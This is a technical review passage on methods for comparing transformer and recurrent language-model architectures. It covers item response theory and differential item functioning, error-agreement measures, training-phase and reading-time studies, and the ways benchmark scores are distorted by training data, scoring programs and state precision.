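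An invariant item has the same $a$ and $b$ in every group. To check this, an analyst can estimate the difficulties separately for transformers and recurrent models, but cannot compare them directly. Only the difference $\theta-b$ enters the formula, so adding 0.6 to every ability and every difficulty in one group changes no prediction. Aligning the two scales requires anchors, items that the analyst assumes are equally difficult for both groups. The DIF of any other item $j$ is then

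$$\Delta b_j=(b_j^{R}-b_j^{T})-\text{average of }(b^{R}-b^{T})\text{ over the anchors}$$

where $R$ stands for recurrent models and $T$ for transformers. Here is an invented example, in which each scale has its zero at the group's average ability.

| Item | Difficulty, transformers | Difficulty, recurrent models | Difference | DIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | −0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Anchor 2 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |
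| Item 3 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Item 4 | 0.00 | 1.74 | 1.74 | 1.14 |

The anchor items are 0.60 harder for the recurrent models, which the method counts as lower ability. Item 4 is harder by a further 1.14, and the analyst divides this extra difference by its standard error to see whether it could be chance.

Every DIF estimate depends on the anchors. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) compared human raters with nine language models on a ten-question form for rating hateful comments. They aligned the scales using a single question as the anchor. With this anchor, the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much higher on the language models' scale than on the human scale. A different anchor would have moved all the other questions up or down by the same amount.

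### Large effects in language-model data

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, applied the method to translated benchmarks. They tested 102 open models on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 open models on 400 MMLU questions in seven languages. The two groups were the same models' answers in English and in another language. For the DIF test, they fitted a simpler formula, with the same discrimination for every item, to each language separately. Their anchors were the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages. For MGSM, this gave 63 anchors and left 187 items to test.

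On average, 48.3 per cent of the tested MGSM items and 31.8 per cent of the MMLU items differed significantly from English. The mean absolute shift was 1.14 logits for MGSM and 1.50 for MMLU. Swahili raises the MMLU percentage considerably, with 69 per cent of items flagged, compared with an average of 24 per cent in the other five languages.

These effects are large by the standards of human testing. *Mantel-Haenszel DIF and PROX are Equivalent!* reports that the Educational Testing Service, a large American exam organisation, starts its most serious class of DIF at 0.64 logits. Well-made exams often show little DIF. For example, *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) found no item with significant DIF by gender or race.

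The share of flagged items also depends on how precisely the data determine each item's difficulty. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) illustrates that an item gives the most information about models whose ability is close to its difficulty. With 100 models, the standard error of a shift between two languages is roughly 0.3 logits if half the models get the item right, and 0.6 if 95 per cent do. This difference in precision may be why MMLU had larger shifts than MGSM but fewer flagged items. Within MMLU, business questions had a larger mean shift than science and engineering questions (1.84 against 1.66), but Dhar and colleagues flagged a smaller share of them (33 per cent against 45).

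Aligning the languages is harder. Dhar and colleagues write that the anchors avoid having to assume equal ability in both languages, but in their appendix they call matching on ability ill-defined here, because language itself affects performance. The anchors do allow average ability to differ, but the analysis then assumes that translation left the anchors' difficulty unchanged. Stable difficulty ranks are weak evidence for that, because if translation made all the items harder by the same amount, their ranks would stay the same and the method would produce a lower ability estimate in that language.

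Item-level differences can be just as large between models that answer in the same language. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. On Web of Lies, a BBH task where every answer is "Yes" or "No", BgGPT got all 122 "Yes" items right and all 128 "No" items wrong, while Hebrew-Gemma did exactly the reverse. Yet they scored 49 and 51 per cent overall. The two-parameter formula cannot describe this pair, because it gives the model with higher ability a better chance on every item.

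To capture such patterns, Luo and colleagues placed models and items on a map and lowered a model's predicted chance of success on an item as the distance between them grew. They also added a term for how well each model does on items with a particular correct answer. Removing that term's contribution from the scores moved one model from 396th place to 814th and another from 344th to 97th, although the two differed by only 14 correct answers.

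### A handicap on every item

DIF analysis can miss the very problem that a comparison of architectures most needs to detect. Suppose answering by letter is harder for recurrent models by $\gamma$ logits. With discrimination set to 1 for simplicity, the log-odds that model $m$ answers item $j$ correctly are

$$\theta_m-b_j-\gamma\,r_m\,x_j$$

where $r_m$ is 1 for recurrent models and $x_j$ is 1 for letter-format items, and both are otherwise 0. If every item uses letters, $x_j$ is always 1, and a recurrent model's log-odds become $(\theta_m-\gamma)-b_j$. The data then determine only $\theta_m-\gamma$. A model with ability 1.0 and a handicap of 0.8 gives the same answers as one with ability 0.2 and no handicap. More questions do not help, and no item shows DIF.

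An analysis of letter-format MMLU alone would therefore count Mamba-2's deficit as lower ability, although the deficit nearly disappeared in cloze format. Li and Ni (2026) point out in *Measured or Real?* that averaging over more items does not remove a prompt effect that is present in every item. They also compared two small transformers on the ARC-Easy science questions, where Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points without solved examples but trailed it by 16.6 points with two. Presenting the examples as earlier turns of a chat removed Llama's drop on ARC. If such a drop is spread evenly over the questions, an analysis of the two-example answers alone would attribute it to lower ability.

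If most items carry a handicap, the analyst may even flag the wrong ones. Suppose 90 per cent of the items carry the 0.8-logit handicap and the analyst aligns the scales on the average of all items. That average shifts by 0.72 logits, so the affected items show DIF of only 0.08 logits, while the unaffected ones appear 0.72 logits easier for recurrent models. Choosing anchors with stable difficulty ranks would not reliably prevent this, because items with the same handicap keep their order relative to one another.

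The anchors must therefore come from another format. If every model answers each question in both letter and cloze format, the cloze versions have $x_j=0$ and can serve as anchors, so the letter versions will show a shift of $\gamma$. This assumes that cloze format does not itself favour one architecture over the other. If it does, the analysis recovers only the difference between the two formats' effects and cannot separate them. Recall-free questions in a third format would give a partial check.

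Correcting scores statistically within one format is a poor substitute for testing in a second format. Luo and colleagues compared letter scoring with scoring the text of each option for 17 models, and the two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.98. The correlation fell to 0.88 when the letter scores were adjusted for each model's tendency to do better when particular labels were correct. The adjustment was meant for label effects, not architectural handicaps, but it shows that a plausible correction can move scores further from those in another format.

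### Testing for DIF between architectures

No published study appears to have tested a language-model benchmark for DIF between architectures. Ye and colleagues describe the use of item response theory to detect DIF across model families as "still nascent", and note that some benchmark items may favour certain model designs. *Position* (2025), which argues for tests designed specifically for AI, says that measurement invariance between models "cannot be taken for granted" because developers fine-tune them to different degrees on different data.

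The closest studies compare individual models or group them by something other than architecture. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), language models answered a 44-item personality questionnaire while simulating people with given demographic characteristics. For 22 items, the strength of the link between the item and the personality trait it measures differed significantly between DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B-it. Shao, Tao and colleagues compared nine models from Chinese and international providers in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026). They treat the differences between the groups as exploratory associations, not effects of architecture.

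A study of architecture would need many more models than these. For two groups of $n$ independent models and an item that half of each group gets right, the standard error of the shift is about $\sqrt{8/n}$. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 1.14 logits at the usual 5 per cent level, the analyst needs about 48 models in each group, or about 153 for a shift of 0.64 logits. Correcting for hundreds of tested items raises both numbers. Human testing has the same constraint, and *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) discusses minimum sample sizes. In the physics study, two of the three samples had too few women for accurate results.

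Few recurrent models come from independent training runs. Even the recurrent models that Arora and colleagues tested with repeated prompts include versions of the same design trained on different amounts of text. Public leaderboards list thousands of models, but many are fine-tuned versions of the same few. If 100 models come from ten families of ten, and answers to an item within each family correlate at 0.5 beyond what ability predicts, they provide about as much information as 18 independent models, since $100/(1+9\times0.5) \approx 18$. Models from separate families can also share errors, which reduces the effective number further.

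Models with common ancestry can also behave differently on individual items. Luo and colleagues describe two variants of Mistral 7B whose totals on a 250-item task about humorous misspellings of names differed by only four. One was about 30 points better when the correct answer was A, and the other about 35 points better when it was C. Because differences this large occur within one architecture, an item-level gap between a single transformer and a single recurrent model is weak evidence of an architectural effect.

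A smaller study could estimate the average letter handicap $\gamma$ instead of testing items one by one. This pools the information from all the questions, but differences between models still limit the precision of the estimate. Suppose the handicap varies among models of the same architecture with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. With three models of each architecture, the standard error of $\gamma$ is at least $0.5\sqrt{1/3+1/3}$, or 0.41, however many questions they answer. Even an estimated handicap of 0.8 logits would then be at most about two standard errors from zero.

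Ideally, the analyst would start with matched runs from several developers, with more than one training run of each design if the budget allows. If most of the recurrent models come from one developer and most of the transformers from another, DIF between them may reflect training data. Comparing architectures within each developer's models reduces this problem. The analyst should also run the same test on models that share an architecture, such as transformers from two developers. If as many items show DIF there, architecture is an unlikely explanation for the original result.

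Existing leaderboard results would not be enough, even with better groups. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the Open LLM Leaderboard scores its BBH questions by which answer letter a model gives the highest probability. The leaderboard covers thousands of models but has no cloze versions of the questions to use as anchors. The analyst would have to rerun the models and choose the anchors before seeing the results.

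Finally, someone has to read the flagged items, because DIF alone does not make a question unfair. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* points out that when about 5 per cent of items are flagged, many of the flags may be due to chance. Real DIF may also come from something the test is meant to measure. If a reading question is harder for recurrent models because the answer appears once, early in a long passage, removing it would hide a real weakness.

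## Whether architectures learn, err and predict readers alike

Testing for DIF takes dozens of models of each architecture. A simpler check needs only two models and compares which questions they miss. Their total scores don't show how much those misses overlap. Two models that each get 80 of 100 questions right may miss the same 20, or they may miss 40 different questions between them. Models with unequal totals can also behave much alike, for example if the weaker one misses every question the stronger one misses and 20 more.

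### Agreement corrected for chance

Counting agreements is not enough, because accurate models often agree by chance. If two models have accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ and their errors are unrelated, they are both right on a share $a_1a_2$ of the questions and both wrong on a share $(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency, which subtracts this expected agreement:

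$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. Unrelated errors would give a value of 0. The table shows four invented pairs of models on a test of 100 questions.

| Errors of the two models | Accuracies | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | $c_{\text{obs}}$ | $c_{\text{exp}}$ | $k$ |
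|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 80%, 80% | 64 | 32 | 4 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Mostly shared | 80%, 80% | 76 | 8 | 16 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Never shared | 80%, 80% | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.68 | −0.25 |
| Shared as far as possible | 80%, 60% | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

The models in each of the first three rows would tie on a leaderboard, and those in the last row would be 20 points apart, yet the models in the last row make more similar errors than those in the first or third.

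Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. To avoid this, Goel and colleagues propose a measure called CAPA, which uses the probability that each model gives to each option:

$$c^{p}_{\text{obs}}=\text{average of }\sum_{o}p_1(o)\,p_2(o),\qquad c^{p}_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\times\text{average of }\frac{1}{n-1}$$

The averages are over the questions, $n$ is the number of options, and $\bar p$ is the average probability a model gives to the correct option. CAPA combines the two quantities as $k$ does. Suppose the models in the second row put all their probability on one of four options, and choose the same wrong option in 10 of their 16 shared errors. Observed agreement falls to 0.86 and expected agreement to 0.653, so CAPA is 0.60 instead of 0.75.

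CAPA also depends on how confident the models are. If a model always gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and each of three wrong answers 0.2, its observed and expected agreement with an exact copy of itself are both 0.28, so the CAPA is 0. Models that behave identically can therefore have a low CAPA because they are unsure.

Without correction, forecast errors can correlate even when the forecasts are unrelated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and finds that their errors correlate at 0.74 to 0.82. It defines error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), so the models' errors on each question all include the same outcome. If half the outcomes are "yes" and two forecasters guess independently of each other and of the outcome, with a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors correlate at $0.25/(0.25+0.04)$,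 or 0.86. The three models may well make similar forecasts, but this correlation does not establish it, and the study does not separate the effects of architecture from those of training data.

### Shared errors in released models

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from a public leaderboard, using BBH and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their errors were. This trend was steeper for models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it.

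Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both miss a question choose the same wrong answer. Across 349 models on one leaderboard, such pairs agreed 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent for random choices. On another leaderboard, with 71 models and only four options per question, the figures were 60 and 33 per cent. After correction for chance, the two rates of agreement are closer, at 0.34 and 0.40.

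Part of this agreement may come from faults in the tests. If 30 questions out of 1,000 have a wrong answer key, good models will give the same correct answers to them and be marked wrong. Those 30 can make up at most 6 per cent of the errors of a model that misses 500 questions, but 30 per cent of the errors of one that misses 100. Measured errors would then become more alike as models improve, even if the models' real mistakes did not.

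Kim and colleagues also estimated what makes a pair of models agree on wrong answers. On the larger leaderboard, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points to their agreement, and having the same architecture added 7.6. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement rose by about 5 points.

Kim and colleagues classified models by the software class that runs them, so their figure for architecture is weak evidence about the effects of attention and recurrence. Llama, Qwen and Gemma count as three architectures although all are transformers, while the Falcon3 transformer counts as a Llama. Many models in a class are also fine-tuned versions of one base model, so they share its training as well as its design. Whether a model was a mixture of experts made almost no difference to agreement (estimates of 0.1 and 0.5 points, neither significant). That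 analysis doesn't test whether two mixture-of-experts models agree with each other more than with dense ones.

Goel and colleagues more directly compared a state-space model with a transformer from the same developer. The table gives CAPA for the 7-billion-parameter Falcon3 Mamba, the Falcon3 transformer of the same size, and two transformers from other companies.

| Pair | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
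|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Mistral 7B | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Mistral 7B | 0.024 | 0.158 |

They conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning, since the two Falcon3 models agree fairly well despite their different designs. The table also supports the opposite reading, because the Falcon3 transformer agrees with each outside transformer more than twice as much as Falcon3 Mamba does. Among the instruction-tuned models, the Falcon3 transformer agrees more with Llama and Mistral than with Falcon3 Mamba.

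Neither reading is secure, because the two Falcon3 models differ in accuracy. Kim and colleagues list the instruction-tuned Falcon3 transformer at 41 per cent and Falcon3 Mamba at 34. Goel and colleagues kept the outside transformers within 5 points of Falcon3 Mamba but set no such limit for the Falcon3 transformer. More accurate models tend to share more errors, so the Falcon3 transformer's higher agreement with Llama and Mistral may have nothing to do with attention. The agreement values are also low enough that differences in confidence could matter.

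Shared errors can also affect test scores when one language model grades another's free-form answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was 10 percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version. Judges gave higher marks to models with similar errors even after the analysis allowed for accuracy. If recurrent models share fewer errors with transformers, a transformer judge would wrongly accept fewer of their mistakes and score them relatively low. Neither study tested whether this happens.

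A cleaner measurement of shared errors would use models from a matched run and include two training runs of each architecture. Two transformers that differ only in their random seed also disagree on some questions, so only disagreement beyond that level would be evidence of an effect of architecture.

### How word predictions develop in training

A study of next-word prediction comes close to this design. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter transformer of the Pythia design, a 169-million-parameter RWKV model and a 130-million-parameter Mamba model. All used the same tokenizer and about 2 billion tokens of English web text. They trained each architecture six times with different seeds, and models with the same seed received the same sequences at the same steps.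 The other training settings followed each architecture's original recipe where possible.

At ten points between step 10 and step 4,000, Michaelov and colleagues recorded the probability each model gave to one word in each of 77,999 sentences. None of the sentences occurred in the training text. They then tried to predict these probabilities from simple properties of the words:

- how frequent the word is
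- how often it follows the one to four words before it (its n-gram probability)
- how close its meaning is to that of the preceding words, measured by comparing word vectors from a separate, simpler model

The n-gram estimate falls back on shorter sequences when a longer one is missing from the training text. Suppose the text never contains "sat on the old mat", but does contain "on the old" 60 times and "on the old mat" 3 times. The estimate for "mat" is then $0.4\times3/60$, or 0.02, where 0.4 is a fixed penalty for dropping a word.

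All three architectures went through the same sequence. Their predictions first came to resemble word frequencies, then the statistics of word pairs, then those of longer sequences. To separate the overlapping influences, Michaelov and colleagues fitted a regression at each point in training:

$$\log p_{\text{model}}=\beta_0+\beta_1\log p_{\text{frequency}}+\beta_2\log p_{\text{5-gram}}+\beta_3\,\text{similarity}+\text{error}$$

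In the first phase, the weight on frequency rises sharply and the weight on similarity also rises. In the second, the weight on frequency falls while the weight on five-word sequences rises. After that, the weights change slowly. The same phases appeared in existing transformers of 14 million to 12 billion parameters, though not always at the same step.

The variation in log probability explained by the three properties peaked at 86 to 98 per cent, depending on the model. This happened early in training, when the models did little more than reproduce word frequencies. The share then fell, but it was at least half for every model throughout training, except in the first steps.

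Differences between architectures were small. From step 80 onwards, the log probabilities of any two of the 18 models correlated at 0.93 or higher, whether the models shared an architecture or only the training text. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the correlation by at most 0.07. Because the same lower limit covers both kinds of pair, it does not separate the effect of architecture from that of the seed.

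Models whose log probabilities correlate at 0.93 can still differ in ways that matter. If log probabilities have a standard deviation of 3 across words, predicting one model's values from another's gives a typical error of 1.1, which is a factor of three in probability. Correlation also ignores constant differences. If one model gave every correct word half the probability that another did, their log probabilities would correlate perfectly, but the first model's loss would be 0.69 higher. A single correlation for all words can also hide differences on particular kinds of word, such as those between Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3.

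The test also leaves out the conditions under which recurrent models and transformers should differ most. Each word had only the earlier part of its own sentence as context, which a fixed-size state can easily hold, and the longest n-gram covers four preceding words. Michaelov and colleagues point out that late in training, the three properties explain less in the largest transformers, which by then already score higher than smaller models on benchmarks. Their own Mamba and RWKV models were small and were trained on only about 2 billion tokens. The study is good evidence that architectures learn the basic statistics of English in the same order, but weak evidence about anything they learn later.

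### Predicting human readers

Another test of similarity compares models with people. Psychologists have long used language models to study how readers anticipate words, and in earlier work transformers almost always predicted readers' brain responses better than older recurrent networks did. *Revenge of the Fallen?* (Michaelov, Arnett and Bergen, 2024) repeated the comparison with 14 Pythia, Mamba and RWKV models of 130 million to 3 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile.

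The researchers used six datasets of the N400, an electrical brain response that is larger when a word is unexpected, and six of reading times, measured from eye movements or from key presses that reveal the next word. For every word, they computed each model's surprisal, $-\log p(\text{word}\mid\text{context})$, and measured how well surprisal predicted the human data alongside other known influences.

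On every N400 dataset, a recurrent model, usually Mamba, gave the best predictions. Results for reading times were mixed, and on the two eye-tracking datasets Pythia, a transformer, did at least as well as both recurrent models at every size. With so few models, the N400 advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but Mamba's disadvantage on eye movements was. Performance mostly differed more between sizes of one architecture than between architectures.

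How well a model predicts text explains part of the pattern. Larger models predicted the brain response better on four of the six N400 datasets but did worse on most reading-time datasets, perhaps because they predict words too well to resemble a human reader. Mamba predicts text better than a Pythia model of the same size and, as expected, mostly did better on the N400 and worse on reading times. RWKV also beat Pythia in about 15 of 24 N400 comparisons and lost on eye movements, even though it predicts text worse than Pythia and so should have done worse on the N400 and better on reading times.

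The amount of context may help explain RWKV's results. Michaelov and colleagues gave the models only the current sentence for the N400 data and for the one reading-time dataset on which the recurrent models clearly did better. They gave the models the whole preceding passage for the other reading-time datasets, on which Pythia usually did better. But the single sentences came from controlled experiments and most of the passages were natural text, so the kind of text could equally be responsible. Rerunning the models on the passages with only the current sentence as context would help separate the two explanations without new human data.

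Even a close match with readers would not show that a model processes language as people do. One theory is that readers must immediately compress what they have read, which resembles a recurrent state. Another is that they retrieve earlier words by their features, which resembles attention. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that their results cannot be used to choose between the two theories. The study is two years old and does not cover Gated DeltaNet or hybrids.

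### Early and late information

Differences in memory should show most clearly when the position of the relevant information varies. RWKV has a built-in decay that gives earlier tokens less weight, so it should favour recent information. Attention can reach every position equally easily, yet in the experiment by Behera and colleagues, Pythia favoured the beginning over the middle and Mamba did not.

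Averaging can hide such preferences. The scores below are invented, but the difference between beginning and middle is similar to the one Behera and colleagues measured.

| Position of the answer | Transformer | Mamba | Transformer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 61 | 57 | 4 |
| Middle | 56 | 57 | −1 |
| End | 63 | 66 | −3 |
| Average | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The position of the answers, like the mix of tasks, can therefore determine which model ranks first. An evaluator can avoid this by placing the same answers at several positions and reporting a score for each position.

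Position preferences also depend on the prompt template, and instruction tuning may change them too. The Falcon3 comparison shows that instruction tuning changes shared errors. A base model's next-word predictions on single sentences are therefore a poor guide to how a chat model built on it will handle a long document.

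## What comparisons of released models can show

Leaderboards rank released models, which differ in much more than architecture. Their developers chose different training text, token budgets, tokenizers and post-training, and each can affect a score. Merrill and colleagues ran ten open base models through one set of benchmarks and warn that the differences in data make the results less meaningful for judging architectures. The table gives some of their average scores, in per cent.

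| Model | Design | Training tokens | Compute (10²³ operations) | Mathematics | Code | Science, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Transformer | 6T | 2.6 | 54.6 | 30.9 | 66.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Transformer | 36T | 17.3 | 67.2 | 46.2 | 78.7 |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B | Hybrid | 6T | 2.6 | 55.1 | 32.4 | 70.0 |
| Nemotron-H 8B | Hybrid | 15T | 7.2 | 54.6 | 37.1 | 72.4 |
| Falcon H1 7B | Hybrid | 12T | 5.5 | 65.7 | 45.3 | 75.7 |
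| RecurrentGemma 9B | Hybrid | 2T | 1.0 | 32.1 | 23.7 | 61.6 |
| Falcon Mamba 7B | Recurrent | 6T | 2.5 | 33.7 | 14.6 | 64.2 |
| xLSTM 7B | Recurrent | 2T | 0.9 | 18.3 | 3.1 | 36.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Hybrid MoE | 25T | 5.4 | 53.2 | 47.3 | 78.6 |
| Kimi Linear | Hybrid MoE | 6T | 1.0 | 68.5 | 30.3 | 77.5 |

The two dense transformers, Olmo 3 and Qwen 3, are 12.6 points apart in mathematics and 15.3 in code. Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, which come close to a matched pair, are 0.5 points apart in mathematics and 1.5 in code. Two developers' models with the same architecture can therefore differ at least ten times as much as one developer's models with different architectures.

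Training budget also varies with architecture in this table. The two purely recurrent models were trained on 2 and 6 trillion tokens, and the two transformers on 6 and 36 trillion. Comparing models with equal budgets does not solve the problem. Falcon Mamba and Olmo Hybrid have about the same size, token count and compute, yet Olmo Hybrid scores 21 points higher in mathematics. A difference in training text, rather than Olmo Hybrid's attention layers, could easily produce a gap that large, since mid-training on selected text raised Olmo 3's mathematics average from 23 to 60 per cent without any change of architecture.

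Equal token counts can mean unequal amounts of text. If one tokenizer averages 4 bytes per token and another 4.5, six trillion tokens are 24 terabytes of text for one model and 27 for the other. The label "base model" is also imprecise. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports that NVIDIA's pretraining text already included instruction-style examples in code, mathematics and science.

NVIDIA also added some synthetic retrieval data to improve results on tasks like those in RULER, the long-input benchmark. At 64,000 tokens, its base model scored 87.5 on RULER, while Qwen3-30B-A3B, an MoE transformer of similar size, scored 63.6. The Mamba-2 layers, the extra data or both may have contributed to this lead.

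### Scores that look like breakdowns

Some models in the study by Merrill and colleagues did far worse on one test than on a closely related one:

| Model | Low score | Related score |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba | HumanEval (Python functions to complete): 0.1 | MBPP (short Python problems): 37.5 |
| xLSTM | MBPP: 1.3 | HumanEval: 13.3 |
| Kimi Linear | MultiPL HumanEval (the same problems in other programming languages): 1.1 | HumanEval: 72.4 |
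| Kimi Linear | Jeopardy trivia, multiple choice: 54.1 | Jeopardy trivia, free answers: 77.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | MATH: 4.6 | GSM8K: 86.3 |

Lack of ability does not explain most of these scores well. Falcon Mamba and xLSTM are both purely recurrent, but they do very poorly on different coding benchmarks, Falcon Mamba on HumanEval and xLSTM on MBPP. Falcon Mamba also scored 15.7 on HumanEval in other programming languages, so it could solve some of the problems. Kimi Linear did worse at picking trivia answers from a list than at producing them itself, although producing them is normally harder.

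The MATH score of Nemotron 3 Nano is the easiest to check, because NVIDIA tested the same base model. Merrill and colleagues found 77.1 on HumanEval and 4.6 on MATH, while NVIDIA reports 78.1 and 82.9. Developers have an interest in high scores, but that hardly explains a gap of 78 points on MATH and only 1 on HumanEval. Even xLSTM, the weakest model overall, scored 11.3 on MATH.

Merrill and colleagues do not explain these scores when they discuss the results. One possible cause is the program that extracts an answer from the model's text. A HumanEval prompt ends partway into a Python function, so the model usually starts by writing the spaces that indent the next line. If the program drops one of those spaces, correct Python code will not run, but C++ or Java code would be unaffected. That would fit Falcon Mamba's results, but it is a guess. On MATH, a scorer might look for a final answer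 in a form that the model does not use, or cut the text off before the answer.

Reading the outputs would usually show whether the failures come from the model or the scorer. Wrong methods suggest that the model lacks the ability, while correct solutions marked wrong suggest a fault in the scorer. A small sample is enough to detect a common fault. If a fifth of the failures were due to formatting, a random sample of 20 failures would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

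A single faulty score can also distort an average. Nemotron 3 Nano's mathematics average of 53.2 is slightly below Olmo 3's, but with NVIDIA's MATH score it would be 79.3, the highest in the table. Kimi Linear's code average of 30.3 is also just below Olmo 3's 30.9. Without the two tests in other programming languages, Kimi Linear would average 42.1 and Olmo 3 29.9.

### How software changes a score

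The program that runs a model can change its answers, for example through the precision it uses for the recurrent state. A recurrent layer rounds its whole state after every token, so small errors can build up, whereas an attention layer rounds each token's key and value only once, when it stores them.

A state value of 1 that should shrink by 0.1 per cent at each token can get stuck at 1 when stored in the 16-bit format bfloat16. The format keeps only eight significant binary digits, so the next value it can store below 1 is about 0.996. The program calculates 0.999, rounds it to the nearest available number and stores 1 again. After 1,000 tokens the value should be 0.37, but it is still 1. Stochastic rounding avoids this bias by choosing between the two neighbouring numbers at random. Here it would round down about a quarter of the time, which gives the right value on average.

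*Lost in Rounding* (Weng, Chen and Liu, 2026) measured the effect of storing the recurrent state at lower precision in six hybrid reasoning models. Each model attempted 590 mathematics problems with its state stored in 32 bits and then in bfloat16, with nothing else about the model changed. The models could write at most 32,768 tokens per problem.

| Model | Accuracy, 32-bit | Accuracy, bfloat16 | Answers cut off, 32-bit | Answers cut off, bfloat16 | Change in length |
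|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.6% | 70.8% | 118 | 223 | +27% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 92.5% | 87.3% | 36 | 81 | +8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 95.9% | 94.6% | 16 | 24 | +7% |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 | 90.0% | 90.5% | 0 | 17 | +19% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 89.3% | 88.8% | 1 | 31 | +20% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 92.9% | 93.4% | 26 | 27 | +1% |

Five of the six models wrote longer answers with a bfloat16 state than with a 32-bit state. Only Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron 3 Nano lost a significant amount of accuracy, mostly on answers that reached the token limit. State precision can therefore change a comparison between models. Qwen3.5-9B trails Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 by 3.7 points with a 32-bit state and by 18 points with bfloat16.

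The token limit explains part of Qwen3.5-9B's loss. When Weng and colleagues raised the limit to 128,000 tokens and reran the problems on which either version had run out, the accuracy gap shrank from 14.7 points to 6.9. Most of the answers that still did not finish were repeating the same text exactly. Stochastic rounding brought accuracy back to 87.6 per cent with the same 16-bit storage, so the rounding bias did more harm than the low resolution. The problem extended beyond mathematics to programming, where Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 each lost about 13 points.

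Developers have run into the same problem. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that storing the state in another 16-bit format made answers up to 40 per cent longer when NVIDIA also compressed the rest of the model to 8 bits. Stochastic rounding fixed this, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) uses it too. Weng and colleagues also cite a bug fix in vLLM, a widely used program for running models. For one Nemotron model, switching to a 32-bit state reduced the share of answers that hit the token limit from 23 per cent to 0.25 per cent. Weng and colleagues recommend that evaluators report the precision of the state, the average length of the answers and how many reached the limit.

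Padding is another risk. To process several prompts together, a program often pads the shorter ones with blank tokens. Attention can give the blanks zero weight, but a recurrent layer will update its state on them unless the program makes it skip them. Blanks before the prompt can leave unwanted content in the state, and blanks after it can make the state decay. Neither Weng and colleagues nor Merrill and colleagues measured this effect, but an evaluator can test for it by running the same prompts alone and in a batch of mixed lengths.

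Programs also save time by reusing work on text that several prompts share, such as solved examples. An attention layer stores each token separately, so the program can keep the shared part and discard the rest. A recurrent layer has only one running state, which the program must save exactly where the shared text ends, because a state saved later would contain part of another question. Merrill and colleagues had to switch off one optimisation for shared text, along with compilation, before their hybrid scored properly in vLLM.

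These settings also affect speed. At a length of 4,000 tokens, the transformer Olmo 3 generated 2,164 tokens per second. Olmo Hybrid was faster with compilation, at 3,077, and slower without it, at 1,565. Its developers needed to turn compilation off to get reliable scores, but they report that later improvements to vLLM recovered much of the lost speed.

Merrill and colleagues also found that the newest version of the standard transformers software library did not work with RecurrentGemma or xLSTM, so they ran those two models on older versions. Updating the library changed Olmo 3's scores by less than 0.25 points, which suggests the version matters little when a model runs correctly. A faulty layer is harder to notice than a failure to load, because the model still runs and may just look weak. Nathan Lambert, who led Olmo Hybrid's post-training, calls open-source support for new architectures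 "horrific" in Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*. He expected the software for this generation of hybrids to need another three to six months of work.

### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

Developers see results that they do not publish, so their design choices are also evidence about architecture. The Chinese company MiniMax built a hybrid, MiniMax-Text-01, but later used full attention in every layer of another large model, M2. MiniMax (2025) explained the decision in a post titled *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

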